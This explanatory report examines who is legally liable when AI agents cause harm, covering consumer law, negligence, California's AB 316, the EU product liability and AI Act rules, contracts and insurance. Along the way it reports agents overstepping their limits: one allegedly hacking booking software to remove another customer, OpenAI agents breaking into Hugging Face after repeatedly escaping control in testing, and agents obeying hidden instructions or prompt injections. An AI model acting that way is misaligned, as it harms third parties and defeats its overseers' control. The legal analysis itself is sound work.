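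Older FTC cases may be more useful to the traveller. In 2014 the agency took action against Apple, Google and Amazon over charges that children had run up in apps without their parents' consent. Apple and Google settled, and in 2016 a federal court held that Amazon's billing had been unfair. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits do not outweigh that injury. A provider whose agent regularly bought things beyond its users' limits could face the same argument. The provider would reply that users could have switched on approvals, so the result might depend on how easy the setting was to find.

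The FTC has weaker remedies than the CMA. It usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of section 5, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court removed its quickest way of getting refunds for consumers. The United States also has no general federal data protection law. Businesses must follow California's rules on automated decisions from January 2027, but these cover matters such as jobs, credit and housing, so they probably would not apply to a hotel booking.

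The hotel price-comparison site Trivago told Australian consumers that it would help them find the cheapest rates. In a case brought by Australia's competition and consumer regulator, the Federal Court found in 2020 that Trivago's algorithm gave significant weight to the fees it earned from booking sites, and often placed a more expensive offer above a cheaper one for the same room. In 2022 the court ordered Trivago to pay A$44.7 million. An AI booking agent that promises the best price but favours hotels that pay commission would be in a very similar position. Proving that it favours them could be harder, because experts in the Trivago case could examine a ranking formula, while a language model may have no separate setting for commission.

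The Australian Treasury reviewed how the country's consumer law applies to AI. In 2025 it concluded that the law was broadly adequate, but recommended clarifying some points, such as whether software counts as goods or services.

### Whether existing law is enough

UK regulators often say that agents need no new set of rules. At an event in Parliament in June 2026, an FCA director said the regulator focuses on outcomes and accountability rather than AI-specific regulation (DRCF, *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI*, 2026). However, participants also accepted that regulators and companies would have to consider whether consumers need "new approaches".

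Regulators have admitted other doubts. Kate Jones, who runs the DRCF, wrote in April that agents work at machine speed while the checks on them run at human speed, and that liability becomes "blurry" when agents decide for themselves. The ICO acknowledges that current ways of training models make it hard to comply with data protection law, and has raised the problem with the government. In its call for evidence, it also concedes that policy alone cannot solve many of the difficulties with agents, and asks whether legal uncertainty has caused companies to delay using them or stopped them from doing so.

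The regulators also seem unsure how much to expect of consumers. The DRCF's *Call for Input*, a consultation that closed in July, asked how far people should have to understand and manage the risks of AI. By November the CMA was advising Muse's users to check their settings regularly and perhaps to start slowly. That is sensible advice, but a traveller who ignored it should not lose protection, given the CMA's view that suppliers will always know far more about an agent than their customers.

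Existing law is probably sufficient for complaints about what a company told people. A court can compare an airline chatbot's answer with the airline's policy, or an advertisement for an agent with what the agent does, without any new legal concept. Existing law is less adequate where it assumes that somebody chose the purpose, the data or the decision in advance. The ICO's code could settle many of those questions without a new statute, but it cannot ensure that a company has a record of why an agent opened a particular email.

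Consumer law is also limited to dealings with businesses, and no regulator's guidance can change that. If a personal agent fills in someone's claim for a state benefit and gets it wrong, the agent's provider may have broken consumer law, but the law does not cover the benefits office, which is not a trader. Loosemore wants the government to set separate rules for agents that use public services, and knew of no senior figure who had published a position on the subject by mid-November.

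## Who is liable when an agent causes harm

Regulators can fine a company whose agent misbehaves, but a person who wants compensation usually has to bring a claim. The traveller whose agent booked three nights at $450 each, against a limit of $300 a night, would like to recover the extra $450. Others may suffer worse harm, such as an allergic reaction to food that an agent ordered. Each claimant has to connect the harm to a person or company that can pay. The law makes this easier for people who were injured or lost property than for people who only lost money.

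### Negligence and the cost of a precaution

In a negligence claim, the claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. Under California's rule, set out in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*, people are responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill", even if they did not intend the harm.

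Judges sometimes explain reasonable care as a comparison of costs. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a precaution is due when it costs less than the loss it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that loss.

Suppose a provider's agent makes 10,000 bookings a month and gets 0.5% of them wrong. Those 50 errors cost users $450 each, or $22,500 a month. Checking each price against the user's limit would cost $5,000 a month and stop 80% of the errors, saving users $18,000. A provider that leaves out the check is careless under Hand's test.

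By the same arithmetic, a provider does not have to pay for a check that costs more than the losses it would prevent. With the first check in place, ten bad bookings a month would still cost users $4,500, so the provider would not need a second check that cost $6,000, even if it caught all ten. A start-up with 2,000 bookings a month would save its users only $3,600 with the first check, and could argue that the $5,000 cost was too high. Courts rarely calculate this precisely, and they need figures that only the provider is likely to have. A provider that never measured its error rate would have none to give, although failing to measure it might itself be careless.

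Foreseeability is especially hard to judge when an agent causes the harm. A defendant is generally liable only for the kinds of harm that a reasonable person in its position would have foreseen, though that person need not have foreseen exactly how the harm would come about. Any provider can foresee that a booking agent will sometimes overspend. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes a harder case from Australia. A user told his agent to find him a place in a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly broke into the booking software and removed somebody else to make room. If the allegation is true, the user could say that he had asked only for a place. The agent's provider could argue that hacking was an unforeseeable way to book a class, but that argument has been weaker since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

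The claimant must also show that reasonable care would have prevented the harm. Running the agent again may prove little, because a language model can respond differently to the same request. Statistics on how often the missing check stops errors may help. If it stops 80% of them, it would more likely than not have stopped this one, which meets the civil standard of proof.

Anat Lior, a law professor interviewed by Axios, says a court can infer fault when an autonomous car runs a red light, without examining the underlying data. A court could reason the same way about an agent that paid $450 despite a $300 limit in its settings. Maarten Herbosch, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, thinks the causation problems with AI agents resemble ones that medical malpractice law already handles, according to a summary of his article in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*.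 Patients, too, often cannot prove exactly what difference a doctor's mistake made. The comparison works less well if several companies' agents contributed to the harm.

Another obstacle to the traveller's negligence claim is that American and English courts generally do not compensate purely financial loss unless the defendant took on a special responsibility towards the claimant. The rule prevents one mistake from producing claims by everyone who lost money from it. The traveller can avoid it by suing the provider for breach of their contract. In Britain, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 makes a promise to use reasonable care and skill part of every consumer service contract, so the missing price check would matter in a contract claim too.

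### Vicarious liability

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer was not careless. The claimant has to prove the employment relationship, the employee's wrong, and its connection to the work. If a hotel clerk carelessly sends a guest's medical details to a stranger, the hotel is usually liable. Applying the same rule seems natural when the hotel replaces the clerk with an AI agent.

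Software cannot commit a legal wrong, because it owes nobody a duty of care. A court could still hold the hotel liable if a human clerk would have been careless in doing the same thing, but no established rule requires it to reason that way. More likely, the court would treat the agent's output as the hotel's own, as the Canadian tribunal did with Air Canada's chatbot. The guest would then have to prove that the hotel itself was careless, for example in how it tested the agent.

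Liability is also hard to assign because a company only partly controls an agent it rents. Companies are usually not liable for the wrongs of independent contractors, because they do not direct how contractors work. A hotel that rents an agent can write its instructions and restrict its tools, but cannot retrain the language model. The law firm Baker McKenzie expects disputes to depend on the permissions, credentials, instructions and system access that a company gave its agent. If so, a hotel that let an agent send guests' files to outside addresses would be in a weaker position than one that blocked such transfers.

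Christina Lee, a law professor at the University of San Diego, argues that the usual analysis overlooks the developer. In an article that The Regulatory Review summarises, she calls developers "shadow principals" because they still influence an agent while it works for somebody else. For example, a developer can give a shopping agent instructions, hidden from the user, to favour retailers that share revenue with the developer. Lee proposes adapting the duty of loyalty in agency law to cover such developers. This would help a traveller whose agent chose a hotel for its commission, but would not help much if the agent exceeded the price limit by mistake.

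### California's AB 316

California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. It bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" alleged by the plaintiff. The wording covers every company in the supply chain as well as users, so a person whose agent damaged somebody else's account could not rely on this defence either.

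The statute expressly preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. The traveller's provider could not avoid liability by arguing that the agent chose the room on its own, but it could argue that hidden text on the hotel's page caused the booking, or that the traveller had typed "around $300". If a court found the traveller 20% to blame, it would reduce $450 in damages to $360.

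The claimant must still prove everything else, including carelessness or a defect, a causal link and a recoverable loss. AB 316 gives claimants no new right to compensation or to see the agent's action log. Baker Botts, another law firm, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". Labour unions supported the bill, while TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

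In practice, the barred defence may differ little from the permitted ones. A provider that cannot argue that the agent acted autonomously can still argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. A claimant can at least test the second argument against bug reports, earlier incidents and the provider's own safety evaluations. Barring the first defence is therefore a useful but modest improvement, since courts already tended to treat software as a tool of whoever used it.

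### Defective products in the United States

Product liability lets some claimants recover without proving carelessness. In most American states, a manufacturer is strictly liable when an item differs from its intended design, such as a bottle with cracked glass. This is called a manufacturing defect. Claims about the design itself are harder to win because the claimant often has to show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which again requires comparing costs and benefits. A product can also be defective because it lacks an adequate warning.

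Agents do not fit neatly into the categories of product defect. Every copy of a program is the same, so it is hard to identify one that was made wrong, as one could with a cracked bottle. Herbosch proposes that courts treat flawed or substandard training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make the model developer strictly liable for it. But a claimant would still need to know what was in the data and link it to a specific bad output. A provider's failure to include a price check looks more like a design defect.

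American courts also disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the design of Character.AI's chatbot app proceed, but that ruling does not bind other courts. Even if an agent is a product, American product liability law usually excludes purely financial loss, so the traveller would again have to rely on a contract.

### The EU's new product liability rules

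The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), counts software as a product, alongside electricity and raw materials. It also covers products that companies supply free of charge. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It excludes free and open-source software that nobody develops or supplies commercially.

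The manufacturer of a defective product is liable without proof of fault. According to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), the directive's preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is also a manufacturer, even if another company built the agent. The model developer may be liable as the maker of a component if a defect in the model made the agent defective. A hotel that rents an agent and uses it under the provider's name is probably not a manufacturer unless it substantially modifies the agent.

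Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on a laptop, and the agent deletes the only copies of the user's family photos. A claim might proceed as follows.

1. The user presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the instruction and the empty folder.
2. The court orders the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the action log. Disclosure must be proportionate and the court can protect trade secrets, but it can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form.
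3. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the agent was defective. It also does so if the user shows an obvious malfunction in normal use, or a breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
4. Once the user has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the loss, provided the damage is typical of such a defect.
5. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the user need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.

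The company can rebut each presumption. It can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the agent was on the market and under the company's control. Model developers will probably rely on this defence, since nobody can fully predict what a language model will do. The defence should fail where the general risk was already known. A company that controlled the agent's updates usually cannot escape liability by arguing that a later update introduced the defect.

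A company remains fully liable for a defective agent even if an outsider contributed to the damage, so a criminal's prompt injection would not reduce what the company owes. The user's carelessness can reduce the award. No contract term can exclude or limit the company's liability to the injured person.

### Which losses the directive covers

These rules do not cover the traveller's overspend. The directive compensates only death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, with some exceptions; and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It covers financial losses that result from these harms, such as wages lost during an illness. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), an article in a French trade publication, points out that the directive therefore excludes money an agent loses.

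| What the agent does | Does the directive cover it? | Another possible claim |
|---|---|---|
| Orders food containing an allergen the user had listed, and the user falls ill | Yes, including lost wages | Negligence |
| Deletes a user's family photographs | Yes | Breach of contract by the provider |
| Deletes a company's customer records | No, because the company uses them professionally | Breach of contract by the provider |
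| Books a hotel for $450 more than the user allowed | No | Breach of contract by the provider |
| Sends $1,350 to a fraudster after a prompt injection | No | A refund from the bank, depending on the country and type of payment |

Lawmakers had reasons to exclude financial loss from the directive. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and an agent that books an expensive hotel room doesn't make anyone unsafe. If the directive covered financial loss, courts would have to decide whether each of an agent's purchases was good enough, without asking whether anyone was at fault. But shopping and payment agents mostly put money at risk, so the reform helps least with the errors their users are most likely to face.

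### Progress in the member states

EU countries have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many are behind. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by about August and another twelve countries had draft laws. The firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

Germany's parliament scheduled a vote on its new product liability law for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that week (press release, 2026, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) says the law will cover apps and AI systems from 9 December. Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November, but five days before the 9 December deadline its government had still not put a bill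 before parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

A person generally cannot rely on an EU directive directly against a private company, so the delay might force an Austrian whose agent deleted family photographs in January to claim under the older national law. Courts must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as possible, but they cannot rewrite it.

National laws will also differ somewhat, although the directive is meant to stop countries from being stricter or more lenient except where it allows them to. Finland, for example, will not let manufacturers argue that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, and the directive permits it to exclude that defence. Finland and Sweden also propose to make the presumptions easier to obtain in complex cases, but Reed Smith doubts whether the directive allows that.

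Agents already on sale remain under the old rules. But Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update after the deadline may bring an older product under the new rules. Providers change their agents often, so a booking agent from 2025 may not stay under the old rules for long. A lawyer would have to determine which updates were substantial.

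### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people prove claims based on fault. It proposed the directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). The proposal would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault caused what the AI did.

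National law would still have decided which losses count, so this directive could have helped with purely financial loss in countries that compensate it. But it would have helped the traveller little. A hotel-booking agent would probably not have counted as high-risk, and for systems that were not high-risk, a court would have presumed causation only if it considered it excessively difficult to prove.

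Members of the European Parliament argued about reviving the proposal on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. Her answer is incomplete, because a rulebook that lets regulators fine companies does not by itself compensate the people those companies harm. Brando Benifei, another Socialist, discussed the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the AI supply chain with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

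### How contracts move the risk

Contracts within the supply chain often determine who finally pays. Technology companies commonly disclaim promises about how well a product will work, cap what they owe, and require customers to indemnify them, that is, to cover the cost of other people's claims against them.

Suppose a hotel group rents a refund agent for $2,000 a month under a contract that caps the provider's liability at a year's fees. A faulty update makes the agent pay out $100,000 in refunds that guests weren't owed. The group can claim $24,000 from the provider but loses the other $76,000 unless it can recover the money from guests. The provider may try to recover its $24,000 from the model developer, whose own contract may exclude the claim.

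Caps like this can be fair between businesses. A model developer that charges a few dollars for a task cannot easily insure every refund a customer's agent might issue, while the hotel group can limit the size of refunds. But a cap set without regard to what the agent can spend gives the provider little reason to prevent large losses. Baker McKenzie advises companies to document who is responsible for what. Reed Smith recommends that contracts specify who supplies security updates and who must hand over evidence in a lawsuit.

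Businesses have less freedom to limit their liability in contracts with consumers. British law does not allow a business to exclude its duty of reasonable care and skill in a consumer service, and courts there can disregard unfair terms. American companies have more freedom, and often require customers to use private arbitration and give up class actions. For a traveller who has lost $450, the cost of bringing an individual claim may matter more than any cap on liability.

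According to ActuIA, JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who give their login details to an agent will bear the resulting losses. Such a warning cannot override payment law, but US payment law already leaves users with most losses of this kind.

A contract binds only those who agreed to it. The person who allegedly lost a place in the Australian fitness class probably never accepted the terms of the other customer's agent, so those terms could not prevent a claim. That person would have to rely on negligence or another general rule, and would have trouble showing a loss worth suing over.

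### What insurance covers

A company can pass some of its risk to an insurer, but its policies may not cover an agent's mistakes. General liability insurance mainly covers injury and property damage. Technology errors and omissions insurance covers customers' financial losses when a product or service fails, so it is the most likely to cover bad hotel bookings. Cyber insurance covers attacks and data breaches, and might cover a prompt injection. Each policy has a deductible, an amount the company must pay first, so a provider with 50 claims of $450 each month might never receive a payout.

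Some insurers have narrowed their cover. Since January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Other insurers sell specialised policies. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, introduced one that can pay when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. The policy would be less useful if an agent was already making the same mistakes when it was assessed.

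In Europe, Reed Smith advises companies to check that their insurance covers lost data and psychological injury, which people can claim for under the new directive. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), an article for German insurance brokers, warns that existing business policies may have gaps. Insurance can also improve safety if insurers charge less to companies with price checks and good logs. To set those discounts, insurers need data on how often agents fail, which few companies publish.

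### Strict liability or fault

The dispute over liability rules is partly about who should pay for errors that reasonable precautions would not prevent. In the booking example, a provider that installs the $5,000 check has taken reasonable care, so under a fault rule its users bear the remaining $4,500 of monthly losses. Under strict liability, the provider would pay the $4,500 and could spread it over all 10,000 bookings, at 45 cents each.

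The best argument for strict liability is that a large company can absorb or insure many small losses more easily than the few users who suffer them. The price of the service would then reflect the harm it does. Claimants would also not have to establish how careful the company had been, which is very hard from outside. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, compares AI to a phone charger that explodes, for which "we hold the manufacturer liable".

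Defenders of fault-based liability answer that users decide what an agent does, whereas a charger has a single function. If the provider always paid, users would have less reason to set clear limits, and some might accept a risky booking knowing they could recover the money if they disliked it. Providers might also withdraw useful services. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. He thinks negligence law can still push companies towards stronger testing, as it has in computer security.

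The better rule probably depends on the harm. The case for strict liability is strong for injuries and destroyed property, because victims may have had no chance to protect themselves. For overspending, the law would first have to define what counts as an error. A provider could reasonably guarantee that an agent will stay within a numerical price limit, since a simple program can enforce one, but not that each user will like the room the agent books. Strict liability for exceeding such a limit would avoid most arguments about what the user wanted.

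### Developers or deployers

A separate dispute is over which company should pay. Lior argues that the labs that build the most advanced models are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, though companies that host and deploy the models may deserve a share. Only the developer can retrain a model, and it can see a fault recurring across hundreds of customers' agents. It may also have more money than a small provider. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that the gaps in liability are most serious for model developers.

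The best argument for holding deployers and providers liable is that they choose what the agent can do. A model developer does not know that a hotel has let an agent issue refunds of any size, and could not set the right limit if it did. The argument is even stronger for open-weight models, because anyone can download and modify them beyond the developer's control. If deployers were never liable, they could connect an unreliable model to a bank account and leave its developer to pay for the losses.

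Each company is best placed to prevent different failures, so if the same one were always liable, some of the others would have too little reason to prevent theirs. The provider should usually be liable for the traveller's overspend, because it could have put the price limit in the payment tool. It makes more sense to hold the developer liable if a model ignores clear restrictions across many products or attacks outside computers. But a victim may not know which failure occurred. The EU directive deals with this by making each liable company responsible for the whole loss and letting the companies divide it among themselves afterwards. American and British claimants would benefit from a similar rule for agents.

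### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, making the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

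Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He added that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports since the attack.

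OpenAI's reply could help its defense, because if every major laboratory has the same problem, OpenAI may have been no less careful than its competitors. But the reply also suggests that the industry knew agents could behave this way, which supports the claim that the attack was foreseeable. Courts also do not always accept an industry's usual practice as reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Hand held that tugboat owners should have carried working radios even though few other owners did.

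The case will test public nuisance law more directly than negligence law. The state has to show a substantial and unreasonable interference with a public right, but does not have to prove that any particular person suffered a loss. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a public nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing of its dangers. OpenAI can argue that its case is different because those companies sold a product to the public, while its agents escaped from a test.

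The new EU directive is also weak on harm during testing. A manufacturer has a defence if it never placed a product on the market or put it into service, and a company could use that defence for an experimental model. This is one reason Van Sparrentak wants a European liability law that covers testing and development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc.

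Private claimants may learn more about what they have to prove from a different lawsuit. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman over ChatGPT on 1 June 2026, with claims including negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). California's case could still help private claimants indirectly. If it reveals what OpenAI knew about its agents before the attack, the company will find it harder to argue in later cases that nobody could have foreseen what the agents might do.

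## How far laws written for AI cover agents

Legislatures have also passed laws about AI itself. The broadest is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. It covers agents, but its strictest duties apply only to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and not before December 2027. US state laws mostly deal with catastrophic risks from the most powerful models, or with decisions about people's jobs, homes and loans. None of these laws settles who bears the cost when an agent with a $300 limit books a $450 room.

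### Whether an agent is an "AI system"

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. It regulates AI systems, which it defines as machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their inputs how to generate outputs, such as recommendations or decisions, that "can influence physical or virtual environments". An agent that makes payments plainly influences its environment. The European Commission's question-and-answer page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act* concludes that this definition and the one for general-purpose models are enough to cover agents, though it describes the Commission's thinking on agents as "only preliminary". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) goes through the definition element by element and finds that agents meet all of it.

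Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, unless the use is purely personal. The company behind the booking agent is a provider even if it is American, as long as it offers the agent in the EU. A hotel that rents a refund agent is a deployer, and a hotel that builds one for itself is both. A traveller who uses the booking agent for a holiday is neither, but a freelance consultant who uses it to book a room for a client meeting is a deployer.

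### How intended purpose decides the risk class

Most of the Act's demands apply only to high-risk systems. Their providers must manage risks, keep technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and show that the systems are accurate and secure. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its intended purpose is on a list in Annex III. The list covers particular uses in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and essential services. It is exhaustive, although the Commission can add to it.

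The list of high-risk uses does not include booking hotels, buying groceries or answering complaints. Nannini and colleagues therefore place travel-booking assistants and customer-service agents, including those that issue refunds, outside the high-risk class. They note an exception for customer-service agents that feed into credit or insurance decisions. A furniture shop's assistant, for example, becomes high-risk if it also judges whether a customer is creditworthy enough to pay in instalments.

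The intended purpose is the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. This definition works well for a program that only ranks job applicants, but a general assistant can rank applicants and also book flights. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), it is unsettled whether a provider can avoid the high-risk class by how it describes the agent, or whether authorities may look at how people actually use it.

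The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, classify a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, especially where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption against broadly marketed systems and warns that the standard may be hard to meet.

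A provider that sells "an assistant for any office task" could therefore face the full set of duties because a customer might use it to screen CVs, while one that sells a hotel-booking agent would not, even though a traveller could use either to book the same room. The guidelines are not binding, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) gave the end of 2026 as the target for the final version.

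Providers cannot avoid the high-risk class by adding a human approval step or splitting the work among several agents. Human involvement doesn't change what a system is for, and the European Commission would assess linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. Systems for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks are exempt unless they profile people.

A customer can also become a provider by changing an agent's intended purpose, for example by using a general agent to screen CVs. It then takes on the provider's duties. Under a 2026 amendment that Gardhouse and colleagues describe, the original provider must then supply documentation, information on known failure modes and technical access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. A small firm that ignores such a warning would have to prove that the agent is safe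 without being able to see how it works.

### What applies now and what Parliament postponed

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Hogan Lovells' *The month in 5 bytes* (2026) attributes the delay partly to unfinished technical standards and guidance.

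| Duties under the AI Act | Apply from | Effect on the hotel booking |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation and exploiting vulnerabilities | 2 February 2025 | Covers the agent, but only for conduct likely to cause significant harm |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Fall on the model developer, not on the agent's provider as such |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Covers the agent when it deals with a person |
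| High-risk duties for Annex III uses | 2 December 2027 | None, if the provider offers the agent only for booking |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | None |

The transparency duty in Article 50 is the one that matters most for ordinary commercial agents. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) expressly cover agents that make bookings, negotiate contracts or buy things. Such an agent should disclose that it is artificial and for whom it is acting. A provider that cannot tell in advance whether its agent will meet a human should design it to identify itself whenever such contact is reasonably likely. The agent should also remind its own user that it is artificial at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation.

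If the booking agent emails the hotel's receptionist, it should therefore say that it is an AI acting for the traveller. But the Commission excludes from the disclosure duty exchanges between machines whose outputs are not meant to reach a person. In the original example, the agent filled in a web form and the hotel's reservation system confirmed the booking, so the agent probably did not have to tell the hotel it was an AI. For the same reason, the duty would do little to help a retailer like Amazon that wants to know when an agent is browsing its site.

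The guidelines go further than Article 50 of the statute, which requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system. The duty to name the person behind the agent is the Commission's interpretation. The Commission approved the text on 20 July, but the guidelines will apply only after formal adoption in every EU language (European Commission, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026). Even after adoption, they will not bind courts.

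The duties on model developers are less directly connected to an agent's transactions. Every developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, respect copyright law and summarise the model's training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, report serious incidents and protect them from theft and attack. The Commission can consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether it poses systemic risk.

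Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a voluntary code of practice asks developers of these models to evaluate a model as part of a larger system that uses tools and pursues a goal over many steps, instead of only testing single answers. Every such developer must assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. These assessments could be relevant to an agent that breaks into a booking system, but an agent that forgets a price limit is not a systemic risk.

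### Where the high-risk duties fit agents badly

Suppose the furniture shop's credit assistant is an agent. It handles 200 applications a day and makes about 30 tool calls for each, such as checking income, querying a credit bureau and searching the web. The Act requires the agent's provider to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. If an employee had to approve every call and took ten seconds over each, the day's 6,000 approvals would take almost 17 hours, and the employee would soon be clicking without reading. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) also objects that sending every action to a reviewer complies with the wording of the oversight rule but defeats its purpose.

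If the shop's employee reviews only the final credit decision, the agent may already have sent the customer's details to an outside service, which no reviewer can undo. Nannini and colleagues suggest setting the level of oversight for each action as it arises, based on its risk and the model's confidence. This approach would let a web search proceed but stop a transfer of personal data. The Act allows this because it requires oversight in proportion to risk, autonomy and context. But somebody still has to classify the actions in advance, and an agent with a web browser can take actions that nobody listed.

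The AI Act's logging rules fit agents more easily. High-risk systems must record events automatically, and deployers must generally keep the logs for at least six months. A record of each tool call would show which websites the agent consulted, but not necessarily why the model chose them. The larger problem is that the duty covers only high-risk systems, so the Act does not require the booking agent's provider to keep an action log. A traveller trying to find out where the $300 limit was lost would depend on the provider having kept one voluntarily.

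Accuracy is harder to define. Providers of high-risk systems must state how accurate they are, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this requirement suits image recognition better than tasks with no single correct result. They describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine. The agent found suppliers and met employees' requests, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to anyone who pressed for them. An improved version later lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices and gave away a PlayStation. The newspaper could have learned little about that risk from an average score over all the agent's tasks. Gardhouse and colleagues consider robustness, meaning resilience to errors and to other people's behaviour, a better measure, but difficult to achieve.

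The most awkward concept is "substantial modification". Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must assess whether it complies with the Act. The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the first assessment did not plan for and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) compares this with EU machinery law, where the test is whether an unplanned change creates a new hazard or increases an old one. Physical changes to a machine, such as a new blade, are usually obvious to its owner.

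With an agent, there may be no such moment. The credit assistant might discover customers' social media profiles and start using them to judge applications, although nobody has altered its code, model or instructions. The provider could say that it planned for web searches from the start. A regulator could answer that it never assessed a system that judges people by their social media profiles. *Update Opacity* (2026) lists more familiar triggers, such as a new group of people to assess or a move from supporting decisions to making them, but companies make those changes deliberately.

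Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. If they are right, the lawful way to build the credit assistant is to give it a fixed list of tools and data sources and treat any addition as a change. That would make the agent somewhat less flexible, which seems acceptable in lending. The Commission still has to issue guidelines on substantial modification and on how responsibility is divided along the supply chain, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

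### What US state laws reach

Three states have passed laws for the developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers only 72 hours to report and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and also requires annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

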